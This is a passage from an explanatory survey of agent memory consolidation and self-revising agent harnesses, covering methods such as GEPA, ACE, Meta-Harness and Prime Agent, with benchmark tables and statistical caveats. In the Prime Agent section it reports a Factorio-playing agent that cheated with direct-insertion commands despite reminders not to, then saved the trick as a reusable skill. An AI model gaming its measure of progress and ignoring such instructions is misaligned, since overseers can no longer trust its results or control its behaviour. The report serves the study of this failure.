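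This is one run with each version of the note, so it can't show how often dreaming finds such errors or introduces new ones, but it does show the mechanism clearly. During the game, Claude interpreted each new event to agree with its note. The later review could compare the note with the original observations. A company's records may not settle a dispute as clearly, because if an agent states a falsehood in a session and nobody objects, the transcript will contain the falsehood too.

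### Wikis and search

A larger test used internal documents from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic bought in May 2026. According to 机器之心, there were about 350,000 files containing 420 million tokens. Over 128 sessions, each continuing the previous one's work, agents running Opus 5 read files, wrote linked pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the originals. Anthropic then asked 25 questions about the documents and scored the answers against lists of criteria.

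| What the agent could use | Criteria met (%) |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13 |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48 |
| Search of the original files | 53 |
| Search and the wiki | 61 |

The wiki improved greatly with more sessions, but on its own it never matched search. Combining the two worked best and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than search alone.

With only 25 questions, the 8-point gain over search is uncertain. If the difference had a standard deviation of 30 points across questions, the standard error of the average difference would be 30/√25 = 6 points, and a gap of 8 could easily be due to chance. The rise from 13% to 48% is much harder to explain by chance. All the wiki scores also come from one document collection, and a second set of 128 sessions might have produced a better or worse wiki.

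Tests on legal documents suggest that a wiki is worthwhile when questions need information from several files. On 24 questions about company mergers, over half of which were of this kind, an agent with a wiki scored 87% and one with search alone scored 73%. The wiki gave no clear advantage in a task where the answer was usually in a single file. In another task, the wiki didn't condense the documents at all, growing to 203 kilobytes from 115 kilobytes of source text.

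The instructions for building the wiki also mattered. In a simulated company purchase, several agents wrote contract terms into one shared table and overwrote each other's entries. A legal brief based on that wiki covered only 41 of the 57 required facts. Claude reviewed the failure and changed the instructions to give each contract its own page, written by one agent, with the terms quoted exactly. Coverage improved, but Claude had revised the instructions after seeing what was missing on the same task.

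### Does it repay the computation?

A dreaming run takes from minutes to tens of minutes, depending on how much there is to read, according to kenhuangus. Nobody has to wait for it, but it can use a lot of tokens. If each of the 128 sessions on the Stainless files used a million tokens, building the wiki would use 128 million. If the wiki then saved 20,000 tokens per question, it would take 6,400 questions to make up for that, not counting the value of better answers. That might be worthwhile for a company whose staff consult the same files every day, but it would be a waste for a project that ends next week. Updating an existing wiki should take less work than building one, and Claude Code's consolidation agent saves money by reusing the main conversation's cached text at about a tenth of the normal price.

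Some developers doubt that strong models need consolidation at all. In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, a post for the company Hatchery, Kumar (2026) reports that an agent allowed to search its own event log matches or beats specialised memory systems on the major memory benchmarks. With strong models, adding dreaming to log search did not improve results. Kumar argues that this is because any summary discards details before anyone knows which ones will be needed to answer a future question, whereas an agent searching the log can decide what to ignore once it has the question.

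That argument is strongest when a search can find the answer in one place, and the result of Anthropic's single-file legal task is consistent with this. It is weaker when the answer depends on many files, or when the agent doesn't know there is anything to look for. The agent at Mt. Moon already had a note about a building's position, so it had no reason to search its history for it. The design that Kumar's post recommends still uses summaries, built in layers on top of a permanent log of events.

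### Hippocam: letting unused experience fade

*Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Hippocam, an agent architecture that uses layers of this kind. Hippocam treats the agent's whole working history as its memory and consolidates that history as it grows, without waiting for the end of a session.

One component tracks the agent's current purposes, which can be nested. On Monday, the outer purpose might be to make the tests pass, and an inner one to find the cause of the connection error. When the agent achieves or abandons a purpose, a second component replaces the messages about it with a short summary of the results, the evidence and any lesson. A third component periodically rewrites older parts of the history, including earlier summaries, in more abstract terms.

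An experience the agent keeps using comes up again in its recent work, so later rewrites can reinforce or correct it. An unused experience loses detail with each rewrite. If each rewrite halved its length, a 1,000-token account would shrink to about 31 tokens after five rounds. The system needs no importance scores or expiry dates. It keeps the original messages beneath each summary, and the agent can call a recall tool to open them one level at a time.

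Zeng and colleagues compared Hippocam with six other systems, all using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The table includes four of them. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons, and A-Mem keeps linked notes.

| System | Household tasks | Science tasks | Tasks with feedback | Interleaved tasks | Past conversations | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocam | 97.8 | 81.9 | 81.7 | 88.7 | 77.6 | 71.7 |
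| ACE | 97.8 | 91.9 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| A-Mem | 95.5 | 87.2 | 79.0 | 1.1 | 67.5 | 24.3 |
| Letta | 85.1 | 71.2 | 81.3 | 50.4 | 51.7 | 44.3 |
| ReasoningBank | 85.1 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 2.2 | 18.3 | 0.0 |

Hippocam's strength is that it does well on every kind of test, although ACE did better on the science tasks and Letta did nearly as well on tasks with feedback. The lowest scores are not as bad as they look, because ACE and ReasoningBank store lessons about how to work, while the tests in the last three columns mostly require exact facts. The researchers also had to adapt some systems to benchmarks that those systems didn't support.

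Switching off consolidation, the rewriting of older history, lowered Hippocam's accuracy at choosing software tools from 78.7% to 65.7%. On the household tasks, the agent still succeeded without it, but took 11.7 actions on average instead of 9.6, and in one series it started tasks with 50,700 tokens of context instead of 19,700.

The original messages proved just as important. When Zeng and colleagues disabled the recall tool, accuracy on questions about changed facts in a 64,000-token history fell from 41.0% to 27.0%. Fading is also particularly risky for information that is rarely needed but important, such as the steps for an annual audit or an instruction to leave the billing code alone. The agent can still retrieve the original, but only if it realises from a vague summary that it should look.

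### Writing to a new store

A consolidation run can also damage good notes, much as the model in StaleBench deleted facts that were still correct. If the run overwrites the only copy, the loss may go unnoticed until a later task fails.

According to kenhuangus, Anthropic's dreaming service avoids this by writing its results to a separate output store, which the developer can attach to future sessions. Sessions that start while the service is running use the old notes rather than a half-finished rewrite. The developer can compare the two stores, reject the new one, or go back to the old one if a problem appears later. They can also run the same set of tasks with the old store, the new store and no memory, and keep whichever works best.

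Claude Code's consolidation agent, as finisky describes it, instead works in the memory directory itself. It can read any file but edit only those in that directory, so a bad run can't damage the project's code. It can't delete files, but it can erase a note by overwriting its file with nothing. A version history would make such an edit reversible.

A separate store creates extra work, because any note an agent saves to the old store during consolidation must be copied into the new one. A person may also approve hundreds of changes without reading them carefully. The transcripts need protection because they are the evidence for the next round of corrections. If a company deletes them after 30 days for privacy reasons, a wrong note that survives the first month will be much harder to catch.

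## Agents that revise their own instructions, skills and code

A consolidation run rewrites an agent's notes, and a similar review can rewrite the rest of its harness. A single edit to the harness can improve every later session or stop the agent from working.

In a survey of harness engineering, Weng (2026) traces recursive self-improvement to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. Jürgen Schmidhuber formalized the idea in 2003 as the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that making the change now will earn more reward than continuing to search for a better one. Hardly any useful edit to a real agent could meet that condition. For example, proving that starting Redis before the tests is an improvement would require a formal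 description of the project, the developer and the language model.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues published in May 2025 with the company Sakana AI, replaces the proof with tests. A coding agent edits its own source code and then attempts programming tasks. Every version that runs and can still edit code joins an archive, and new versions can be built from any of them, even those with mediocre scores. According to AI-Native Playbook's *Self-Improving Skills*, the agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 iterations. On Polyglot, another programming benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. *SIA*, a paper on agents that change both their harness and their weights, lists this system among those that leave the weights fixed.

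Most later methods also split the update procedure f into a proposal and a decision. An editor, usually a language model, reads the current harness c(t) and the history H(t) and proposes a new harness c′. An acceptance rule then decides what happens:

c(t+1) = c′ if c′ passes the rule, and c(t) otherwise

The methods differ in how much the editor may change and in how strict the rule is.

### GEPA: rewriting prompts

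A prompt is the smallest part of a harness that is worth editing on its own. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start from a simple prompt, a set of training tasks, a scoring program and a budget of rollouts. A rollout is one run of the system on one task, followed by scoring. GEPA sets some of the tasks aside for validation and then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a small batch of training tasks.
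2. A language model reads the prompt, the trajectories, the scores and any text the scoring program produced, such as compiler errors. It works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
3. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same batch and discards it unless the average score goes up.
4. It scores a surviving prompt on the validation tasks and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation tasks. The text feedback in the second step matters a great deal because it can show what went wrong. If a program fails to compile, reinforcement learning receives only a reward of 0, while GEPA's editor can read which line caused the error.

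In one experiment, the starting prompt for a search system was a one-line request for a query, given a question and a summary of the first document found. The final prompt included an instruction to write a query for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the query should name the region.

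GEPA chooses which prompt to revise at random from those that hold the top score on at least one validation task, with odds proportional to the number of tasks each prompt leads. If prompt A leads on six tasks, B on three and C on one, GEPA picks C a tenth of the time, however poor its average, because C handles one task better than the others do. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the prompt with the best average.

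The table compares GEPA with training the same model's weights by GRPO. The scores come from test questions that neither method had used.

| Method | Rollouts (average) | Multi-step questions | Instruction following | Fact checking | Protecting private data | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Other mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | – | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 27.3 | 48.7 | 45.2 |
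| GRPO | 24,000 | 43.3 | 35.9 | 38.7 | 86.7 | 38.0 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| GEPA | 3,936 | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 54.9 |

Most of GEPA's advantage comes from the multi-step questions and fact checking, where the system has to search for documents and vague instructions hurt performance most. GRPO did better on the AIME competition problems. The starting prompts were very plain, so a developer who has already written careful instructions should expect smaller gains. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B also worked on another model, raising GPT-4.1 mini's average from 53.0% to 62.0%.

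The loop optimizes for whatever the scoring program rewards. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, GEPA produced an instruction padded with facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins, which cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%.

### Agentic Context Engineering: editing one item at a time

GEPA's editor writes a whole prompt at once, which is risky when the prompt is long. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose model rewrote its full set of lessons after every task. At step 60, the lessons were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no lessons.

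ACE keeps lessons as separate items in a "playbook". Each item has an identifier, a short piece of advice and two counters, which record how often it helped and how often it misled the model. The same model plays three roles. The Generator attempts a task and marks which items helped or misled it. The Reflector reads the trajectory and draws out lessons. The Curator turns those lessons into a few new or changed items. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook and compares embeddings to remove duplicates. For example, an item about starting Redis might have eleven "helpful" marks and one "harmful" mark, which came from a project that no longer uses Redis. Changing that item leaves the rest of the playbook unchanged.

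ACE is fast because it applies each edit without validating it first. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated applications such as email, ACE built its playbook with 357 rollouts, compared with 1,434 for GEPA. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the agent's average score was 42.4% without either method, 46.4% with GEPA and 59.4% with ACE. ACE still reached 57.2% without reference answers, because the agent could see whether its code had run.

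Results were worse where the agent had no such signal. In a test where the model learned as it labelled items in financial reports, its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when it saw the correct answers but fell to 67.3% when it didn't. Nothing in ACE rejects a plausible but wrong playbook entry before the agent uses it, and the counters depend on the model's own judgement of which entries misled it.

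### Voyager: storing code as skills

Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built Voyager in 2023. It used a frozen GPT-4 to play *Minecraft* and stored skills as code. The model proposed a goal, such as making a stone pickaxe, and wrote a short program to achieve it. If the program failed, the harness returned the error messages and the state of the game, and the model tried again, up to four times. A separate call to GPT-4 judged whether the goal had been met. If so, Voyager saved the program with an embedding of its description, and later programs could call it.

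Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items as the best earlier agents. Its skills build on each other, since a program for building a furnace can call one for mining stone. However, Voyager added a program to its library after it had worked once in one place, with no guarantee that it would work elsewhere.

### Meta-Harness: editing all of the code

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lets the editor change prompts, retrieval, memory and control code together. In the experiments, each harness was a single Python program. The editor was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and it had access to a folder with the code, scores and trajectories of every harness so far. One evaluation could produce 10 million tokens of logs, so the editor searched the folder with ordinary commands instead of reading it all. In the most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files before each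 proposal.

Once a new harness passes a quick interface check, Meta-Harness runs it on a set of search tasks and saves the results. Unlike the stricter version that Chen and colleagues tested, the original keeps every working harness, whatever its score, because the editor can learn from failures. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds. The method then returns the Pareto frontier, meaning the harnesses that no other harness beats on both accuracy and context length.

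The editor produced much better harnesses when it could read the full logs of the runs. In one test, an editor that saw only code and scores produced harnesses with a median accuracy of 34.6%. Adding written summaries of the runs raised the median to only 34.9%, while adding the full logs raised it to 50.0%. The logs also let the editor separate the effects of changes made together. In a search on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench-2, its early proposals each combined a code fix with the same prompt change, and they scored worse than before. The editor concluded that the prompt change was the cause and tested the fixes without it. It later made a small addition that produced the best harness of the search.

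On three text classification datasets, the chosen harness scored 48.6% on unseen examples, compared with 40.9% for ACE, and used less than a quarter as much context. On nine datasets not used in the search, it averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE. A harness for retrieving solved mathematics problems raised the average score of five models by 4.7 points, although standard keyword search raised it by 3.4 points.

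The result on TerminalBench-2 is weaker evidence. With Claude Opus 4.6, the harness passed 76.4% of the tasks, and the best of the human-written harnesses the search started from passed 74.7%. The difference is one or two tasks, and Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score.

An editor can also rewrite itself, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where the coding agent and the editor are the same program. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), which offers a common framework for these methods, notes that editing only the harness that does the tasks keeps the search predictable, while letting the editor change too may produce a better editor but takes more compute.

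### ContextEvo: revising how the harness manages context

A harness also contains the rules for compaction, for clearing old results and for what each helper agent sees. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats these rules as one "context policy" that a model can revise. Its method, ContextEvo, replays single decisions to determine whether a failure came from the policy or from the model's own reasoning.

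Suppose an agent edits the connection code at step 80, after the harness has cut the log line that mentioned Redis. ContextEvo reconstructs the context at step 80, makes a second version with the line restored, and samples several next actions from each. If the model starts Redis only when the line is there, the policy that cut the line was probably at fault. A model then changes the relevant rule, or leaves the policy alone if the evidence is weak. The replay takes much less compute than repeating the whole task, but it can't show that the task would have succeeded.

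After two rounds with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the score on tasks held back from the editor rose from 40.4% to 45.0% on long terminal tasks, from 72.3% to 75.4% on software engineering and from 82.7% to 85.7% on difficult search questions. The software and search gains amount to two more tasks out of 65 and three more questions out of 98, so they could be noise. When Li and colleagues extracted skills from the same terminal runs instead, the overall score fell from 41.7% to 37.0%. The agent opened a skill in only 20 of the 44 runs they could inspect, and in some runs it followed the skill and lost track of the larger task.

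The policy learned on terminal tasks helped both models on those tasks but lowered their scores on software engineering. An edit that passes a test on one kind of work therefore needs another test before the agent uses it on a different kind.

### When is a gain real?

An acceptance test runs the old and new harness on validation tasks and compares the scores. Suppose the old harness solves 31 of 50 tasks (62%) and the new one solves 34 (68%), a gain of 6 points. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

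√(0.62 × 0.38/50 + 0.68 × 0.32/50) ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5 points. The gain is smaller than its own standard error. If the edit did nothing and both harnesses had a true success rate of 65%, the new one would still come out at least three tasks ahead about 30% of the time.

Comparing the results task by task can help, and it requires no extra runs. Suppose the new harness solves five tasks that the old one failed and fails two that the old one solved. The other 43 results are the same, so only these seven tasks help show which harness is better. If each of the seven were equally likely to favor either harness, the new one would come out ahead on at least five with a probability of 29/128, or about 23%, so the evidence that it is better is still weak.

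Choosing among many candidates makes the problem much worse. Imagine 20 edits that all do nothing, so that every candidate has a 62% chance of solving each task. The score of a single candidate has a standard error of about 6.9 points. On average, the highest of 20 such scores is about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, which gives

62 + 1.87 × 6.9 ≈ 75%

The score would appear to rise from 31 tasks to 37 or 38 without any real improvement. The chance that at least one of the 20 candidates would solve at least 34 tasks is more than 99%. Real searches are somewhat less noisy, because a model solves some tasks every time and others never, and the candidates aren't all useless. But the best score will still tend to be too high, an effect known as the winner's curse.

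The remedy is to run the winner on fresh tasks, where its score in this example would fall back to about 62%. The text classification results for *Meta-Harness* show a similar drop. The best harness scored 56.7% on the search examples, and the chosen one scored 48.6% on the test examples, although the two sets may also differ in difficulty. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) cites evidence that harness searches overfit when the search and the final report share a benchmark. *HarnessCompass* (2026) avoids this by revising the harness on 50 tasks and testing it on 450 others. With 450 tasks, the standard error in the example falls to about 3.2 points, so a 6-point gain is less likely to be due to chance.

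Large gains can be accepted with less caution than small ones. *Self-Harness* (2026) keeps an edit only if it passes validation, and it raised the pass rate from 42.2% to 53.9% for MiniMax M2.5, from 46.1% to 57.0% for GLM-5 and from 18.0% to 36.7% for Qwen3.5. The edits it kept were different for each model because the models failed in different ways. For MiniMax M2.5, they made the agent create its output files earlier and stopped it from running too long.

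A fair comparison also has to count the compute used to find a harness. A developer who runs 60 evaluations to find one could instead use that compute for simple search, making more attempts at each task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) points out that earlier work didn't make this comparison. It did so and found that harness revision beat simple search by 80% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, whose rules the player has to discover, and by 11% on another set of games. Long games suit the method because they give detailed feedback and are unlike anything in the model's training.

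### Continual Harness and Prime Agent

GEPA, Meta-Harness and ContextEvo all search for better versions before release, when they can run the same task many times and nobody depends on the failed versions. The developer then deploys the best version without revising it further. An agent that revises itself after deployment cannot search this way. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), a thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, studies agents that meet each task only once and may be unable to retry because their actions have lasting consequences.

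*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) began with a version of Google's Gemini that played Pokémon games while people kept improving its harness. It completed three of the games, including *Pokémon Crystal* without losing a battle. Continual Harness automates that work. A separate model call, the Refiner, rereads the trajectory and edits the system prompt, memories, skills and instructions for subagents (helper agents that take on part of a job). The game continues from where it was, so a lesson from one level is available on the next. In a later blog post, also titled *Continual Harness*, Karten reports that 62% of the agent's actions across 25 ARC-AGI-3 games came from saved skills, and that the Refiner still needs stronger checks on its evidence.

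The design became part of Prime Agent, an open-source harness from the company Prime Intellect. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Agent*, sort everything the agent may change into four types of entry:

- Prompt notes hold instructions about how to behave.
- Memories hold facts.
- Skills hold procedures that the agent can run.
- Subagent specifications describe roles that the agent can give to a helper.

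The agent can edit an entry itself, or a background call to the model can review recent events and propose changes. The harness applies every edit between turns, so the instructions never change during a response. For each edit, the harness records what prompted it and what it should achieve, and keeps the old version. If an edit later causes trouble, a developer can see where it came from and restore the version before it. The agent can add to the base prompt but can't change it.

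These records make a bad edit easier to undo, but someone has to notice it first. One agent playing *Factorio*, a game about building factories, discovered commands that put materials directly into its machines. It used them despite regular reminders not to cheat, and saved the trick as a skill. This edit was a success by the game's measure of progress. Karten and colleagues conclude that a safe system needs independent checks on results and narrower permissions, as well as rollback.

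Prime Agent also learns less between sessions than its design might suggest. *Continual-ARC* (2026) reports that, by default, the agent reviews its experience every 25 turns but saves the results only for the current session. An entry carries over to later sessions only if the agent explicitly marks it as global. Another agent, Hermes, reviews its memory and skills after a turn once it has made ten rounds of tool calls, and it starts every new session with its memory files and a list of its skills.

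It is unclear how much the self-editing helps. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 30% to 95.5% with Prime Agent, but the 30% figure comes from published results with other harnesses, and Karten and colleagues say the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. Prime Agent also gives models a persistent programming environment and lets them run many subagents, either of which could account for much of the gain. In a contest to train a small language model in fewer steps, the choice of harness made little difference to the final records.

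### Adaptive Auto-Harness: revision on a stream of tasks

*Adaptive Auto-Harness* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured revision more directly by running several methods on the same tasks in chronological order. The tasks included prediction market questions from February 2026 and a series of computer security challenges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 revised the harness.

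Each revision in their own system has four phases. An analyst looks through recent failures and ranks the recurring ones. Researchers test possible explanations, builders turn the findings into changes to prompts, skills or tools, and verifiers test those changes. The research notes stay in a separate workspace, so the reviser has a record of rejected ideas that the working agent doesn't have to read. On prediction markets, the system is meant to learn whether an answer was right only after the market has closed.

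The table includes adapted versions of Continual Harness and of SkillOS, which maintains a collection of skills. An unanswered market counts as wrong.

| System | Markets answered (%) | Correct, of all markets (%) | Security challenges solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 31.5 | 22.2 | 37.2 |
| SkillOS (adapted) | 24.1 | 21.4 | 29.5 |
| Continual Harness (adapted) | 93.3 | 76.9 | 46.4 |
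| Adaptive Auto-Harness | 97.9 | 80.9 | 50.2 |
| Always follow the market | 100.0 | 72.0 | – |

Most of the rise from 22.2% to 80.9% came from answering more often. The unrevised agent was right on about 70% of the markets it answered, and Adaptive Auto-Harness on about 83%. At 70% accuracy, an agent that answered 97.9% of markets would score 69%. The 8.9-point gain over simply following the market is a better measure of what the agent learned. That figure is still uncertain because Liu and colleagues can't rule out that the reviser saw some answers early. They also ran each method only once, gave the methods different amounts of compute, and used simplified versions of other people's systems.

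Adding text to the harness did not reliably improve results. The stored instructions grew in all 16 runs, yet four of the revised agents did worse overall than the unrevised agent. On prediction markets, SkillOS led the unrevised agent by 19.6 points in the second stage of the stream, so a single test after that stage would have shown a benefit. By the fourth stage, its instructions had more than doubled in length, it answered only 3.5% of markets, and it was 20.7 points behind.

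Stopping the revisions can also hurt performance. Liu and colleagues froze some harnesses partway through and compared them with versions that kept changing. The frozen harnesses tended to fall further behind the more the new tasks differed from those before the freeze (r = −0.53).

They also divide the shortfall from an ideal harness into two parts:

expected shortfall = evolution loss + adaptation loss

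Evolution loss arises when the reviser can't build a good enough harness for a task, for example because it is allowed to edit prompts but not tools. Adaptation loss arises when the reviser could build one, but the agent uses a single harness for tasks that need different ones. To reduce adaptation loss, the system can store several versions and have a model choose one for each task. On the security challenges, choosing the best version for each task in hindsight would have beaten a fixed version by 37.5 points. A model choosing in advance is less reliable. On a set of forecasting questions, it did 5.2 points worse than the fixed version, though some answers had leaked into that test.

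Agentic AI's *Harness Self-Evolution* describes work by Lin et al. (2026), who found that writing good harness updates and benefiting from them are separate abilities. Skill at the tasks themselves does not reliably predict either ability, so the model that performs the tasks best may not be the best one to revise the harness.

### Testing edits after release

An edit to a running agent must at least leave the agent working. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the agent receives its own harness as an ordinary programming task and may change it freely. An automatic check then confirms that the edits stay inside the harness folder and that the new harness starts up, but it does not detect bad advice in the harness. If the update session fails, the agent gets a repair task. A broken harness may be unable to repair itself, so if the first repair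 fails, the next one runs on the previous version of the harness, and the one after that on the version before.

Without validation tasks, an agent can still use each new task to test old lessons. In *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026), from Meta, after each task the model reviews the lessons it retrieved and rewrites them to say what would have helped. If a lesson reads "start Redis before running any tests" and the next project doesn't use Redis, the model can limit the lesson to the project where it was true. The method beat memory systems and prompt optimisers on three benchmarks with three models. It corrects only the lessons that the agent retrieves, so a wrong lesson about a rare task can remain for a long time.

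*Harness Continual Learning* (2026) describes a stricter rule, which keeps a new harness separate from the one in use until it passes three checks. It must be valid, do better on the current work, and still succeed on tasks that the old harness handled reliably. The last check would have caught SkillOS's decline on prediction markets if the agent had kept some earlier markets to rerun. This check is also the hardest to carry out, because some tasks can't be repeated. A coding agent can rerun last month's tests, but the developer of a customer-service agent would have to simulate an earlier complaint.

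## Forgetting when the weights stay fixed

An agent can get worse at work it used to do well even if nobody changes its weights, as SkillOS did on prediction markets while its stored instructions grew. People use the model and its harness together, and a new lesson in the harness can interfere with an older one. The frozen model still keeps everything it learned in training, so a developer can get the original agent back by deleting the notes and restoring the original prompt.

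Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters in an October 2026 paper. Their agent used Gemini 3.6 Flash and worked on tasks from three benchmarks. In BIRD, it answered questions by writing database queries. In BFCL, it handled users' requests by calling the functions of simulated services, such as a travel-booking system. In ScienceWorld, it carried out science experiments in a text-based world.

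The tasks came in blocks of 50, each from a single group. After every task the agent learned whether it had succeeded, but it got no sign that one block had ended and another had begun. There were four streams of tasks:

- Topic drift: the agent queries three databases in turn, on Formula 1 racing, a programming community and thrombosis.
- Workflow drift: the functions stay the same, but the right procedure changes. In the first block, users leave out details and the agent has to ask for them. In the second, users give all the details and the agent loses marks for unnecessary questions.
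- Domain drift: the agent moves from ScienceWorld to BFCL and then to BIRD.
- Compound drift: two BIRD databases come first, followed by the two kinds of BFCL request.

ReasoningBank, GEPA and Meta-Harness each revised the harness in separate runs. ReasoningBank retrieved one lesson for each task, GEPA changed only a strategy section of the system prompt, and Meta-Harness validated its edits on tasks from the current block.

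### Measuring gains and losses

At the end of each block, Chen and colleagues saved a copy of the harness and tested it on separate tasks from every group. Let A[t, k] be the accuracy on group k after t tasks, and let B_k be the accuracy with the starting harness. If group k's block ends at τ_k and the whole stream ends at T, the three basic measures are

P_k = A[τ_k, k] − B_k
I_k = the average of max(0, B_k − A[t, k]) over the tests before group k's block
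F_k = max(0, A[τ_k, k] − A[T, k])

Plasticity, P, is how much the agent improves on a group during that group's own block. Interference, I, is how far earlier blocks push accuracy below its starting level before the agent has met the group at all. Forgetting, F, is how much accuracy falls between the end of the group's block and the end of the stream. Each is averaged over the groups, and stability is

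S = −(I + F)

The best possible value of S is zero.

GEPA's results on workflow drift show how this works. Accuracy on requests with missing details started at 53.8% and was 15.5 points higher after the first block. By the end of the second block it was only 2.5 points above the start, so forgetting for this group was 13.0. Accuracy on complete requests started at 77.3% and finished 6.5 points higher. The first block had caused no interference with this group, and there was no later block to cause forgetting. The averages are therefore

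P = (15.5 + 6.5) / 2 = 11.0
I = 0
F = (13.0 + 0) / 2 = 6.5
S = −6.5

The agent lost most of what it learned in the first block, but it still finished 4.5 points above its starting accuracy on average.

Because of the max(0, …) terms, a later improvement in one group can't offset a loss in another, so random variation between tests tends to make S look worse than it is. Most groups had 50 test tasks with eight attempts at each, which gives a sampling error of up to 2.5 points per score. Chance could easily explain a drop of 2 or 3 points in one group, but it is unlikely to explain a drop of 13.

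### More learning, more loss

The table gives plasticity and stability in percentage points.

| Stream | ReasoningBank P | ReasoningBank S | GEPA P | GEPA S | Meta-Harness P | Meta-Harness S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic drift | 0.7 | −1.1 | 1.7 | −4.8 | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| Workflow drift | 8.5 | −4.8 | 11.0 | −6.5 | 3.8 | −0.5 |
| Domain drift | 1.1 | −0.4 | 4.7 | −2.4 | 4.2 | −3.1 |
| Compound drift | 3.1 | −1.4 | 7.5 | −3.3 | 2.9 | −4.4 |
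| Average | 3.3 | −1.9 | 6.2 | −4.3 | 2.2 | −2.1 |

All three methods improved accuracy on average. At the end of the stream, accuracy was 3.7 points above its starting level with GEPA, 2.5 with ReasoningBank and 1.4 with Meta-Harness. Averaged over all the tests during the stream, the gains were 3.1, 2.0 and 1.8 points, respectively.

GEPA learned the most in every stream and had the worst average stability. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between plasticity and stability, but it doesn't always hold. On domain and compound drift, Meta-Harness learned less than GEPA and lost more. It was stable on the other two streams because it rejected at least half of the proposed edits, which left little new material to cause harm. When the researchers made it always accept the best available edit, S fell to −3.1 on topic drift and −5.5 on workflow drift.

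### Rules that reach the wrong tasks

GEPA and Meta-Harness put lessons where the model reads them on every task, including tasks for which they are wrong. On compound drift, the two database blocks lowered accuracy on BFCL requests with missing details by 6.8 points under GEPA and 4.8 under Meta-Harness, before the agent had seen any BFCL tasks. By then, both prompts contained general instructions to explore the available data and to test every query or command before submitting an answer. These instructions suit database work, but they encouraged the agent to search with its tools for details that a BFCL user had left out, instead of asking the user for them.

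Forgetting also occurred between less similar kinds of work. After the ScienceWorld block, accuracy on complete BFCL requests was 5.5 points below its starting level with GEPA and 1.5 points below it with Meta-Harness.

### Old rules that shrink or disappear

A shared prompt also has to hold lessons from every block, and the model that rewrites it may shorten or drop the old ones. Chen and colleagues traced each line of GEPA's strategy to the block that first produced it. On topic drift, rules from the Formula 1 block made up 100% of the text after that block, 75% after the next and 40% at the end. Over the same period, the accuracy gain on Formula 1 questions fell from 7.5 points to 3.5 and then −2.0.

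The change was more abrupt on compound drift. When the stream moved from databases to BFCL, GEPA condensed seven sections on database queries (3,386 characters) into one of 1,034 characters. The share of text from the Formula 1 block fell from 59.5% to 5.8%, and the block's 4-point gain had disappeared by the end of the stream.

The share of text is only a rough guide to what the agent has kept. Rules about the other database in that stream shrank from 100% of the text to 14.7%, yet the agent kept 6 of the 7 points it had gained there. A share can also fall because the prompt has grown. On domain drift, GEPA kept all six ScienceWorld sections word for word and added new ones after them, so the strategy grew from 4,372 characters to 7,621. The ScienceWorld share fell to 57%, but accuracy on those tasks went up. GEPA does not guarantee that old sections stay intact, as the compression on compound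 drift shows.

Measuring the agent's behaviour directly gives stronger evidence. At the start, the agent asked for missing details in only about 4% to 6% of the BFCL tasks that required it. On workflow drift, GEPA's first block raised this rate to 29.8%. In the second block, where such questions were a mistake, GEPA rewrote the instructions to favour immediate action, and the rate fell to 11.2%.

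Meta-Harness went through the same reversal on compound drift. It had written an instruction not to guess missing details into its prompt, memory and skill files, and the agent asked for them in 60.8% of cases. Keeping three copies didn't protect the instruction, because a later edit overwrote all three files with instructions to call functions immediately, and the rate fell to 8.5%. The validation rule couldn't prevent this because it tested edits only on the current block, where acting immediately was correct.

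Chen and colleagues also tested the equivalent of replay by shuffling the four groups from compound drift into one random stream. GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, because lessons for all four groups now had to share limited space throughout. ReasoningBank's fell from 2.8 to 2.3, while Meta-Harness's rose from 0.8 to 1.9. Unlike a weight update with replay, each GEPA revision still rewrites the whole strategy based on only a few recent attempts.

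### Similar requests that need opposite procedures

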